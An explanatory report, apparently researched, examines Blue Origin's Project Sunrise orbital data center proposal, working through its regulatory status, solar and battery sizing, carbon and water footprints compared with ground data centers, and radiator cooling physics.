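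### Environmental review and the pending decision

An environmental review might have made some of the missing figures public. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them. A study of Project Sunrise would probably have had to estimate the number of launches and the mass of the satellites, and it could have examined the claimed savings on the ground. But the FCC has since voted to exempt satellite licensing from these reviews, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026), published on October 1. The vote weakens environmental groups' requests for such a study.

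After the SpaceX decision, the American Astronomical Society argued that the FCC should consider the effects on astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The energy and water claims raise a similar problem, because Blue Origin made them to the FCC, which has no rule requiring figures to support them.

At the end of November 2026, the FCC had not decided on Project Sunrise. It was still reviewing other orbital data center proposals under its regular procedures, according to EconoTimes. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr seems to view them favorably. In a post quoted by Smith, he announced the SpaceX decision and said that Starmind and "competitor constellations" would extend America's lead in AI.

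SpaceX waited about ten months from filing to approval. At that pace, Blue Origin would get its decision in January 2027, although the FCC does not have to move as quickly. When Blue Origin filed in March, it had not yet sent details of the system to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies between countries. It said it would do so "when appropriate", and it gave no date for the revised debris plan.

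## How sunlight in orbit becomes power for computers

Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. A little over a fifth of that would reach a satellite's computers, because the solar cells and wiring lose some of the energy and the satellite's other equipment uses some. In some orbits, time in the Earth's shadow cuts the supply further. These losses determine how large the solar array must be, which affects how much carbon is emitted in making and launching it.

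A satellite with 100 kilowatts of IT power is a convenient example. It could power slightly less than one rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips. This is not Blue Origin's design, and the company's satellites could be much smaller or larger.

### From sunlight to the chips

The solar cells lose the most energy. High-end satellite cells stack several layers of semiconductor that each absorb different colors of light, and they turn about 30% of sunlight into electricity. Ordinary silicon cells convert around 22%.

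Electronics then regulate the voltage and distribute the power around the satellite. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the efficiency of this step at 88% to 95% and uses 92% in a worked example. Some of the power runs the satellite's own pumps, radios and steering. The study allows 25 kilowatts for this equipment for every 100 kilowatts that reach the computers.

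| Step | Lost at this step | Left per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | – | 1,361 W |
| Solar cells | 70% | 408 W |
| Regulation and wiring | 8% | 376 W |
| The satellite's other equipment | 20% | 300 W |

The last two steps together take about a quarter of what the cells produce. At 300 watts per square meter, 100 kilowatts of IT power needs an array of about 330 square meters, somewhat larger than a doubles tennis court. The cells would generate 136 kilowatts, and 125 kilowatts would remain after regulation and wiring. Nearly all of that remaining power would become heat, which the satellite's radiators would have to give off.

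A real array would have to be larger. Radiation damages solar cells, and Turyshev assumes that they produce 85% of their original power by the end of a satellite's life. The example satellite would need an array of about 390 square meters at launch to still deliver 100 kilowatts at the end. With silicon cells that are 22% efficient, it would need about 450 square meters even when new. Turyshev's own design for a 1-megawatt satellite has 5,640 square meters, or 564 for each 100 kilowatts, because its panels are less productive, they age, and the satellite spends a little time in shadow.

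*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a SpaceX Starlink v2 mini satellite has about 105 square meters of panels and generates 28 kilowatts. The example satellite would generate almost five times as much. That is a large increase over a satellite SpaceX already mass-produces, but it requires no new physics.

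### Orbit compared with a solar farm

In a paper on the thinking behind Google's Suncatcher project, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at the company write that a panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth.

A panel that always faces the Sun in orbit receives 1,361 watts per square meter for 8,760 hours a year, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter. That is about eight times the 1,500 kilowatt-hours typical for a fixed panel at a middle latitude, where nights, clouds and low winter sun reduce the supply. The table uses round numbers for the places on Earth and the same 22%-efficient cells everywhere.

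| Location of the panel | Sunlight per square meter per year | Electricity from 22% cells | Advantage of orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit, always in sunlight | 11,900 kWh | 2,620 kWh | – |
| Sunny desert, panel turns with the Sun | 2,800 kWh | 620 kWh | 4 times |
| Middle latitude, fixed panel | 1,500 kWh | 330 kWh | 8 times |
| Cloudy northern Europe, fixed panel | 1,000 kWh | 220 kWh | 12 times |

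Google's figure is fair for the location Google cites. But developers tend to build large solar farms in places with strong sunlight, where orbit's advantage is about half as big.

More efficient cells on the satellite would widen its advantage over a solar farm on the ground. To supply the same 100 kilowatts of computers over a year, a mid-latitude farm with 22% efficient cells would need about 3,600 square meters of panels, roughly 11 times the area of the satellite's array. It would also need batteries or a grid connection for the night. But panels on the ground are far cheaper per square meter, don't need to be launched, and can work for 25 years or more.

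### How constant the sunlight is

Blue Origin claims "near-constant solar power" for its satellites. Whether they would get it depends on the beta angle, which is the angle between the orbital plane and the direction of the Sun. At 0 degrees, the plane is edge-on to the Sun and a satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit, while at 90 degrees the Sun shines straight onto the plane and the satellite never enters the shadow.

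A satellite in a circular orbit passes through the Earth's shadow when

beta angle < arcsin(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,378 km, and h is the satellite's altitude. The limit is 68.0 degrees at 500 km and 51.3 degrees at 1,800 km. A higher satellite can tolerate a smaller angle because the Earth blocks less of its view.

In a dawn-dusk orbit the beta angle is large but not fixed. The Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees, so the Sun moves north and south of the equator over the year. The orbit also leans a few degrees past the poles, and near one solstice the two tilts add up. The smallest beta angle of the year is then

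90° − 23.4° − (inclination − 90°)

At 500 km, where the inclination is 97.4 degrees, the smallest angle is 59.2 degrees. This is below the 68.0-degree limit, so the satellite has an eclipse season. At 1,800 km, where the inclination is 103.7 degrees, the smallest angle is 52.9 degrees. This is just above the 51.3-degree limit, so the satellite stays in sunlight all year.

Turyshev gives a standard approximation for the length of an eclipse:

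share of orbit in shadow = arccos(√(1 − (R / (R + h))²) / cos(beta angle)) / 180°

At 500 km and 59.2 degrees, the satellite spends 24% of each orbit in shadow, or about 23 of 95 minutes. The eclipse season lasts a little over three months, around the June solstice if the satellite crosses the equator northward in the evening and around the December solstice if it crosses in the morning. Averaged over the year, the satellite is in sunlight about 95% of the time.

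People who work on orbital computing sometimes overlook this eclipse season. Turyshev's table of example orbits lists the longest eclipse for a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km as about zero, but Turyshev's formula gives about 21 minutes at the solstice.

The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that Project Sunrise satellites would be in sunlight for more than 99% of their orbital periods. As a yearly average, that figure is right for dawn-dusk orbits above roughly 1,100 km but too high for the lower part of the range Blue Origin requested. Dawn-dusk orbits above about 1,400 km have no eclipses. The FCC approved SpaceX's satellites only up to 1,002 km, and if it set the same ceiling for Blue Origin, every Project Sunrise satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would have an eclipse season.

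The society's figure also assumes that the satellites cross the equator near 6:00. At 1,800 km, a satellite can be up to about 45 minutes off that time and still avoid the shadow all year. But the full constellation would need about 52 to 172 orbital planes. To keep them all close to dawn and dusk, Blue Origin would have to stack many of them at slightly different altitudes. If it spread them across all crossing times instead, some would be close to noon-midnight orbits, where a satellite at 500 km spends 38% of its time in shadow year-round.

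There is good reason to expect dawn-dusk orbits. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends them as a design principle for orbital data centers because they combine nearly continuous sunlight with the short signal delays of a low orbit, and Google has chosen them for Suncatcher. Blue Origin's term "near-constant" is reasonable for satellites in these orbits, but its term "always-on" is true only of the higher ones.

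### Batteries and larger arrays

To keep working through a 23-minute eclipse, the example satellite would need 125 kilowatts throughout, or about 47 kilowatt-hours. Its battery would have to hold more than that when new, because batteries lose capacity with age and wear out faster if they are fully discharged. Turyshev's worked example uses 80% of the charge and assumes that 80% of the original capacity remains at the end of the satellite's life. The battery would therefore need a capacity of about 74 kilowatt-hours, roughly that of an electric car's battery. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, it would weigh about 370 kg.

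That may be optimistic. At 500 km, the satellite would go through roughly 1,500 eclipses a year, or 7,500 in five years. To make the battery last, an operator might use only 30% of its charge in each eclipse, the bottom of Turyshev's range. The battery would then need to weigh about a ton.

The solar array must also be larger, because in sunlight it has to run the computers and recharge the battery at the same time. The table shows what the example satellite would need to keep running through its longest eclipse. The figures are for new, 30%-efficient cells that turn to face the Sun and a battery that returns 90% of the energy put into it.

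| Orbit | Longest eclipse | Sunlight over the year | Solar array | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk, 1,800 km | None | 100% | 330 m² | Backup only |
| Dawn-dusk, 1,000 km | 13 minutes | About 98.5% | 385 m² | 42 kWh |
| Dawn-dusk, 500 km | 23 minutes | About 95% | 450 m² | 74 kWh |
| Noon-midnight, 500 km | 36 minutes | 62% | 560 m² | 116 kWh |

Blue Origin could therefore provide what it calls "continuous baseload compute" in any of these orbits, but longer eclipses require heavier hardware. It could also let the computers pause in shadow. At 500 km in a dawn-dusk orbit, pausing would reduce a year's computing by about 5%. Almost all of that loss would fall within three months, peaking at a quarter of each orbit at the solstice. Pausing might suit a long training run better than a chatbot, whose users expect an answer at any time.

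A higher orbit avoids the eclipses but has more radiation. Turyshev estimates a five-year dose of about 5,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) at 600 km and 12,000 to 20,000 rads at 1,200 km, behind a few millimeters of aluminum. More radiation ages the solar cells faster and causes more errors in the chips, so a satellite in the higher orbit may have a shorter life.

### The carbon cost of building and launching

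Blue Origin's "low-carbon" satellites would burn no fuel to make electricity, but a life-cycle study also includes the emissions from making a satellite and its chips, launching them, and disposing of them. Researchers divide the total emissions by the electricity the satellite supplies over its life and report the result in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Carbon dioxide equivalent expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

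Launch is usually the largest source of an orbital data center's emissions. In a feasibility study for the European Commission, summarized in *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?*, the French consultancy Carbone 4 found that launch, including making the rockets and propellant, would cause more than 70% of the data centers' footprint. To cut emissions significantly compared with data centers on the ground, Europe would need a rocket with a tenth of the life-cycle emissions per kilogram of payload.

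*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a SpaceX Falcon 9 emits the equivalent of 35.5 kg of carbon dioxide for every kilogram it launches, if its first stage flies 20 times. Re-entry adds 16.2 kg, because the heat produces nitrogen oxides as the satellite and the rocket's upper stage burn up. For Starship, SpaceX's larger and fully reusable rocket, the paper estimates a total of 34.4 kg.

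Ohs and colleagues then compared a small solar-powered computer in orbit with the same computer on Earth over five years. When they counted only the solar panels, the figure for orbit was lower, at 7.5 grams per kilowatt-hour with a Falcon 9 launch against 14 on Earth. When they added a battery, the figure for Earth was lower, at 34 grams against 66 for orbit with Falcon 9 and 52 with Starship. They concluded that better rockets alone would not let orbital computing beat computing on the ground.

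The model makes two simplifications that matter for Project Sunrise, one that understates the footprint of solar power in orbit and one that overstates it. First, it assumes that panels in orbit produce 1,367 watts of electricity per square meter, which is all of the sunlight that reaches them. With 30% cells and the other inputs unchanged, the panels' footprint rises from 7.5 grams to about 25, and they lose their advantage over panels on Earth. Second, the model assumes that every kilowatt-hour passes through the battery, which accounts for about 59 of the 66 grams. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would seldom use its battery. With both corrections, a satellite in constant sunlight would have a footprint of about 25 grams. The figure for Earth would also fall a little below 34, since panels there can power the computers directly by day, and the two would be close to equal.

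Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Orbital AI Computing*, applied the same tool to AI hardware. For a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, they found emissions of 198 grams per kilowatt-hour with Falcon 9 and 162 with Starship, again compared with 34 on Earth. A small Nvidia module for light satellites had higher emissions, at 216 to 266 grams. Their figures imply about 173 kg of emissions for each kilogram launched on Falcon 9 and burned up afterward. That is more than three times the estimate by Ohs and colleagues, who have revised their paper since it first appeared, which may explain the gap.

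### Clean compared with what

Both studies compare a computer in orbit with one on Earth that runs on its own solar panels and batteries. Sarwar and colleagues list this as a limitation, because most data centers use the grid, and much of the grid's power still comes from fossil fuels.

*Data centres in space*, by the British climate consultancy the Carbon Trust, compares the emissions from launching a 5-gigawatt orbital data center, the size Starcloud has proposed, with those from running the same data center on the US grid. Launching it would take about 2,000 Starship flights, which would emit around 7 million tons. Running it on the grid would emit about 13.5 million tons a year, or roughly 308 grams per kilowatt-hour.

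The Carbon Trust's own numbers imply that orbital data centers would offset their launch emissions in about six months, compared with running the same computers on the US grid. The consultancy nevertheless calls the idea "climate madness" and argues that the satellites would not come close to offsetting those emissions within the one to three years that an AI chip stays useful. That argument holds when the comparison is with a nearly carbon-free grid like those in the Nordic countries.

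Supporters of orbital computing tend to choose dirtier electricity for the comparison. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a 2-kilowatt unit that weighs 10 kg. Launching it would release 330 to 630 kg of carbon dioxide, depending on the rocket, while running it on Earth with electricity from natural gas would release about 8,000 kg every year. The estimate counts only the carbon dioxide released directly by burning fuel, not emissions from making the satellite and the propellant. It also assumes a very light design, at 5 kg per kilowatt, while Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt for a 1-megawatt satellite.

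Starcloud estimates that a solar-powered data center in space could emit a tenth as much carbon as one on land, according to Scientific American. In *The development of carbon-neutral data centres in space*, Aili, Choi and colleagues also favor orbit, because sunlight is abundant there and deep space readily absorbs heat. They propose software that would send each job to whichever data center, in orbit or on the ground, has the smaller life-cycle footprint.

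The table converts the estimates that give enough detail into grams per kilowatt-hour over five years.

| Estimate | In orbit | On Earth | What it counts in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohs and colleagues | 52–66 | 34 (solar and battery) | Making, launching and burning up the power system |
| Sarwar and colleagues | 162–266 | 34 (solar and battery) | The same, for AI hardware |
| Carbon Trust | 32 | 308 (US grid), near 0 (Nordic grids) | Launch only |
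| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | 4–7 | About 500 (natural gas) | Direct launch emissions only |

These can be compared by calculating emissions per kilowatt-hour for the 100-kilowatt satellite. Turyshev's example of a cluster of such satellites works out to 49 kg per kilowatt, so one satellite would weigh about 5 tons. Over five years of continuous operation, it would supply its computers with 4.38 million kilowatt-hours. At Ohs and colleagues' rate for Falcon 9, launch and re-entry would produce about 59 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. Making the solar panels would add about 19 grams if space panels cause no more emissions per kilowatt than ordinary ones, an assumption that favors the satellite.

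That gives a total of nearly 80 grams, excluding emissions from building the rest of the satellite and from making the chips, which a data center on Earth would also need. With the higher launch rate from Sarwar and colleagues, the total would be about 215 grams.

On the US grid, the same computers would cause carbon emissions of about 340 to 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. That includes cooling and other overhead, which add 9% to 40% to the computers' electricity use, the range that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite. On these figures, Blue Origin could fairly call its computing low-carbon compared with a data center on today's average US grid, but not compared with one that runs on solar, wind or nuclear power. None of these estimates is for New Glenn, the rocket Blue Origin would use.

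### Short lives and burning metal

The emissions figure also depends on how long the satellites last. If the example satellite worked for three years instead of five, its figure would rise from 80 grams to about 130, because the same emissions would be spread over less computing. Google tested one of its AI chips with a proton beam and found that the memory, the most sensitive part, began to behave irregularly at almost three times the radiation dose expected over five years. Radiation would therefore not necessarily end a chip's life early in a well-shielded satellite at 650 km, the altitude Google studied.

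The chips may become outdated first. On Earth, the owner can then replace the servers and keep the building, the cooling system and the power supply. An orbital operator without repair robots would have to discard the panels and radiators along with the chips, then launch a new satellite.

All of these carbon figures omit some effects of re-entry. A satellite that burns up leaves fine particles of aluminum oxide high in the atmosphere, where the American Astronomical Society says they could seed clouds and alter Earth's heat balance. Ohs and colleagues left out the particles because they had no reliable way to convert the effect into carbon dioxide, and Carbone 4 did not study the upper atmosphere. If all 51,600 Project Sunrise satellites weighed 5 tons and lasted five years, more than 50,000 tons of hardware would re-enter every year.

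## How satellites are cooled without water, and where water is still used

Data centers on Earth pass their computers' heat to the air, and many evaporate water to do so. A satellite has to radiate its heat as infrared light instead, which uses no water but requires large panels.

How much water Project Sunrise could save depends on which data centers it would replace. Some use about two liters for every kilowatt-hour their computers consume, and others use almost none.

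### Water evaporated on site

In a typical cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles down through moving air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the building. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator has to drain and replace some of the water regularly, which brings the total to around 2 liters per kilowatt-hour.

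Operators measure direct water use with a ratio called water usage effectiveness, or WUE:

WUE = liters of water used on site / kilowatt-hours of IT energy

Attenni and Bartolini (2025), in *Environmentally-Conscious Cloud Orchestration Considering Geo-Distributed Data Centers*, collected figures published by large cloud companies. WUE at Microsoft's Azure data centers ranged from 0.023 in Italy to 2.24 in Arizona, with most of the figures from 2022. The Arizona figure is about what a site would use if it removed all its heat by evaporating water. In cooler places, operators can cool with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only on hot days.

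Data centers in similar climates can use very different amounts of water per kilowatt-hour. Azure reported 0.03 liters in Ireland, while Meta's figures for its Irish site work out to about 0.75, presumably because the two companies use different cooling equipment.

"Used" is also ambiguous. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, while consumption is the part the site does not return, mostly because that water evaporates. Attenni and Bartolini define WUE by withdrawal, which includes water the site later drains into a sewer.

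The usual source for US totals is a December 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimates that US data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023 and used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The average is a little under 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. The laboratory modeled the total because companies publish too little data to add up. Attenni and Bartolini found that Google reports each site's water withdrawals but not its IT energy, and that Amazon gives only a worldwide average WUE of 0.18. The 2023 total predates many of the largest AI data centers.

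### Water used by power plants

Most coal, nuclear and gas plants use steam to drive a turbine, then cool the steam back into water. With cooling towers, a coal or nuclear plant typically consumes about 2.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 0.8. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost none. Weighting these figures by each source's share of US electricity gives an average of about 1.2 liters.

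Lawrence Berkeley's estimate of indirect use is much higher, at about 800 billion liters in 2023, or 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Much of the difference comes from evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. It is debatable whether to count this water as data center use, since it would evaporate even if data centers bought no electricity, and many reservoirs also supply farms and towns. But even at 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, indirect use would be about 210 billion liters, or three times the direct use.

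The two kinds of use combine as follows:

liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy = WUE + PUE × liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The table applies the formula to five Azure sites, using the US average of 1.2 liters of water for electricity. The last column gives the direct water use of a site with 100 kilowatts of IT power, the same power as the example satellite.

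| Azure site | Direct use, liters per kWh | Direct and indirect use, liters per kWh | Direct use per year at 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.24 | 3.7 | 1,960,000 liters |
| Texas | 1.82 | 3.4 | 1,590,000 liters |
| Illinois | 0.79 | 2.4 | 690,000 liters |
| Wyoming | 0.23 | 1.6 | 200,000 liters |
| Iowa | 0.19 | 1.6 | 170,000 liters |

Replacing the Arizona site would directly save about twelve times as much water as replacing the Iowa site. If the water used by power plants is included, it would save little more than twice as much. The real gap could be wider or narrower because local grids differ from the national average.

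Attenni and Bartolini weight each site's water use by local scarcity, so moving a job out of a desert counts for more than moving it out of a rainy region.

### Closed loops and dry cooling

Many new AI data centers advertise closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes past the chips. The term can mislead, because the site still evaporates water if the loop passes its heat to a cooling tower. To avoid that, the operator needs dry coolers, which use fans to blow outside air over the pipes, much like a car's radiator. A site with dry coolers needs very little water for cooling after the loop is first filled.

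Dry cooling usually takes more electricity, especially on hot days, when the operator may also have to run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Google's two Nevada sites are consistent with this. In 2023 the Henderson site withdrew about 1 billion liters of water and had a PUE of 1.08, while the Storey County site withdrew 7 million liters and had a higher energy overhead, with a PUE of 1.19. Google does not publish the sites' sizes, so the water figures are not a fair measure of efficiency.

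If dry cooling caused all of that difference, it would use an extra 0.11 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Power plants would use another 0.13 liters of water to generate that electricity, or 0.5 liters by Lawrence Berkeley's broader count. In a place like Arizona, where evaporative cooling uses more than 2 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, dry cooling would still save a good deal of water overall.

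By 2026, several of the largest AI developers had adopted cooling designs that evaporate no water. Microsoft adopted one for its data centers in August 2024. It planned to pilot the design in Arizona and Wisconsin in 2026 and expected new sites using it to start opening in late 2027. The first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, also uses a closed loop without evaporation. Chip designs are making this easier. Nvidia says water as warm as 45°C can cool its Vera Rubin systems, and outside air can bring water back to that temperature on most days without a chiller. But the change is far from universal. xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis with cooling towers, which evaporate water, and planned a plant to supply them with treated wastewater.

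This weakens the argument that moving computing to orbit would save water. A satellite launched in the 2030s would probably replace a new data center rather than one built in 2015. If the new data center used dry cooling, the direct saving would be close to zero, and most of the remaining saving would be water used at power plants. That saving would also nearly disappear if the data center ran on wind and solar power.

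### Cooling in a vacuum

A vacuum insulates well, like the gap in a thermos flask, so heat can build up in a satellite even though space is cold. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard, told Michigan Public (2026) that a satellite has to get rid of all the heat its computers generate.

The satellite must first move heat from the chips to its radiators, which are large flat panels. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes a design that Nvidia and SpaceX announced on December 1, in which a pumped liquid carries the heat to radiators that unfold in orbit. Google relies mainly on heat pipes, according to The Decoder's *AI in space requires new cooling tech and cheap rockets*. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end, condenses at the cold end, and returns through a wick. A heat pipe has no moving parts to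 fail, but a pumped loop can carry more heat over a longer distance.

The International Space Station uses pumped ammonia for cooling and can shed about 70 kilowatts of heat, so the basic method is well proven. But its pumps have failed, and astronauts went outside to replace them in 2010 and 2013. An orbital data center would have no astronauts on board, so it would need spare pumps or a design that keeps working if one fails.

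The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that leaves a radiator:

power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Power is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero (300 K is 27°C). Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter gives off

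0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 413 watts

Shedding 100 kilowatts therefore takes about 242 square meters of radiating surface. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so a panel of about 121 square meters is enough.

The example satellite would need a larger panel, 151 square meters, because its other equipment brings the heat it must shed to about 125 kilowatts. The panel also absorbs heat from outside. A face turned to the Sun, with white paint that absorbs 20% of sunlight, would take in about 272 watts per square meter, or two-thirds of what it gives off. Engineers therefore try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun, which is fairly simple in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays roughly to one side.

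Avoiding heat from the Earth is harder because the planet fills much of the view from a low orbit. At 500 km, each face of a panel edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth would still absorb around 58 watts of the Earth's infrared light per square meter. The radiator would therefore have to grow to about 176 square meters, roughly half the area of the satellite's solar array in constant sunlight.

Nearby satellites can also obstruct cooling. Google plans to fly its satellites in tight clusters, and The Decoder reports that they must not block one another's sunlight or escaping heat. If Blue Origin spaced its satellites evenly around each orbit, they would be tens of kilometers apart, too far to cause this problem.

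### Hotter radiators and hotter chips

Because heat output rises with the fourth power of temperature, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller.

| Radiator temperature | Heat given off per face | Panel for 100 kW, no outside heat | Panel for the example satellite, with heat from the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W/m² | 121 m² | 176 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 605 W/m² | 83 m² | 114 m² |
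| 350 K (77°C) | 766 W/m² | 65 m² | 88 m² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 956 W/m² | 52 m² | 70 m² |

The chips limit how hot the radiator can run. Heat flows from hot to cold, so the chips have to be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. If the temperature drops 30 degrees between chip and radiator, a radiator at 57°C means chips at 87°C. Many data center chips slow down at around 90°C to prevent damage, which would rule out the last two rows. Hot chips also waste more electricity and wear out sooner, and nobody can replace them in orbit.

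A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could keep the chips cool while the radiator ran hot. The pump would need at least 23 kilowatts of power in theory, and perhaps 47 in practice, to raise 100 kilowatts of heat from 300 K to 370 K. If the radiator absorbed no outside heat, it would shrink from 121 to about 77 square meters, even though it would also have to shed the pump's heat. But the solar array would have to grow by about 125 square meters to run the pump, so the satellite would be larger overall.

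Experts and enthusiasts disagree about how serious the cooling problem is. *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (Pan, 2026) argues that cooling may be the industry's biggest obstacle. The technical blog post *Cooling in space* (Longest Path Search, 2026) concludes that the problem is quite manageable, because a radiator at 330 K would need only about 22% of the solar panels' area.

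That 22% is optimistic. The post assumes solar panels that produce only 150 watts per square meter, so they are large compared with the radiator. It also assumes the radiator runs as hot as the chips, and it leaves out heat from the Sun and the Earth. For the example satellite, whose panels are more productive, the share would be about 35% at the same radiator temperature. The post's main conclusion still holds: a radiator of that size is feasible, and the difficulty is making it light, reliable and cheap enough to launch thousands of times.

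SpaceX claims in *STARMIND*, its web page on its constellation, that its satellites cut the power needed for cooling by a factor of ten because they have no chillers, cooling towers or fans. That is plausible, because a radiator needs little power beyond what the pumps use. But cooling is only part of a satellite's overhead. For every 100 kilowatts that reach its computers, the example satellite uses 25 on other equipment, including some that a building does not need. That is a larger overhead than at three of the five Azure sites in the table.

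Radiators also cause a problem for astronomers. The American Astronomical Society warned the FCC that the infrared glow of Blue Origin's satellites could blind sensitive instruments, and said the company had proposed no binding limit on it. A hotter, smaller radiator would not reduce the total heat emitted, because the satellite has to shed the same amount at any temperature. The solar array would also glow, because it turns most of the sunlight it absorbs into heat. In the example satellite, it would give off about twice as much heat as the radiator. The infrared light the constellation would add to the sky therefore depends largely on the power of its satellites, which Blue Origin has not stated.

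### Results from test satellites

Two companies have run data center chips in orbit, but neither appears to have published measured temperatures or heat loads by early December 2026.

The single Nvidia H100 on Starcloud's satellite draws up to 700 watts, and a panel of less than one square meter could radiate that heat at 300 K. The example satellite would have to radiate well over 100 times as much heat.

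Google's test satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of the company's AI chips, called TPUs. A SpaceX rocket launched it on October 1, 2026. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Google planned to run the chips for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat. Travis Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite. At the end of October, Beals announced the first AI response from a TPU in orbit (*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, 2026).

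Running the chips in short bursts makes cooling easier because the satellite can absorb heat while they run and release it while they are idle. Suppose the chips gave off 1 kilowatt of heat and it spread through 30 kg of aluminum. In 15 minutes, the metal would warm by about 33 degrees Celsius even if none of the heat escaped. Engineers could then size the radiators for the average heat output rather than the peak.

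The 15-minute limit comes from Google's design, not from physics, because Google could have chosen larger radiators. Beals called the mission "a very minimal test". But Blue Origin promises "continuous baseload compute", and neither test has publicly shown that a large group of AI chips can run around the clock in orbit. The Nvidia and SpaceX design has not flown either, though Nvidia aims to launch it in 2027. GeekRadar notes that a satellite with plenty of electricity might still have to slow its computers if it could not shed the heat.

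*From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (Naser, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each satellite report how much more heat it can handle, so that the network can send demanding jobs to satellites with spare cooling capacity. This would make better use of a constellation's radiators, but it would not increase the total heat they could shed.

### Water for chips, rockets and launch pads

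A satellite that uses no water in orbit still needs some before it gets there.

| Use of water | Orbital data center | Data center on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Yes | Yes |
| Making other equipment | Satellite, solar array, radiators | Building, cooling system, power supply |
| Making rocket propellant | Yes | No |
| Launch-pad water systems | Yes | No |
| Cooling during operation | None consumed | Almost none to over 2 liters per kWh |
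| Generating electricity | None | Depends on the source |

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers repeatedly with extremely pure water. A common estimate is 8,300 liters for each 300 mm wafer. One wafer yields perhaps 55 chips the size of an H100, or about 150 liters per chip. An H100 running at full power for five years uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, and a data center with the US average direct water use would consume more than 11,000 liters to cool it. So even if the memory and other parts needed several times as much water as the processor, manufacturing would account for a small share of the total. Moving a data center to orbit doesn't reduce the water used to make its chips, and it would need more chips if its satellites failed early.

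Rocket launches use water in ways that a data center on the ground does not. New Glenn's upper stage burns hydrogen, which producers usually make by reacting natural gas with steam, and both stages carry liquid oxygen, which takes a lot of electricity to make. Many launch pads also release large volumes of water at liftoff to absorb sound and heat. NASA's pad for its Space Launch System uses about 1.5 million liters per launch.

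A New Glenn launch would use roughly 2.6 to 4.3 million liters of water, or about 190,000 to 300,000 liters per satellite if the rocket carried fourteen satellites of 5 tons each. This estimate assumes that the launch uses as much pad water as NASA's rocket, 25 tons of hydrogen at 20 liters of water per kilogram, and 1,000 tons of liquid oxygen at half a kilowatt-hour of electricity per kilogram. It also assumes that each kilowatt-hour takes 1.2 to 4.5 liters of water.

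Spread over five years of computing, this water use comes to about 0.04 to 0.07 liters per kilowatt-hour. If the satellites lasted only three years, it would be 0.07 to 0.12. These figures are all below the direct water use at the five American sites in the table. But they are above the 0.023 liters that Azure reported in Italy, and a dry-cooled data center running on wind or solar power could use less water over its life than the satellites.

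Orbital data centers would also change where water is used. New Glenn launches from Cape Canaveral, so the launch pad water would come from Florida rather than from a town near a data center in Arizona or Texas. That could benefit places short of water even if the national saving were small.

Blue Origin's claim that its computing would run without "additional draw" on water supplies is therefore true in the narrow sense that a satellite consumes no water while it operates.

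## How much computing the constellation could hold

How much computing Project Sunrise could do depends equally on the number of satellites and the power of each:

total IT power = number of satellites × IT power per satellite

Blue Origin has stated only the number of satellites, so the table shows three possible power levels. They are illustrations, not Blue Origin's designs.

| IT power per satellite | Total for 51,600 satellites | AI chips per satellite | AI chips in total |
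|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 1.03 GW | 12 | 620,000 |
| 100 kW | 5.16 GW | 60 | 3.1 million |
| 1 MW | 51.6 GW | 600 | 31 million |

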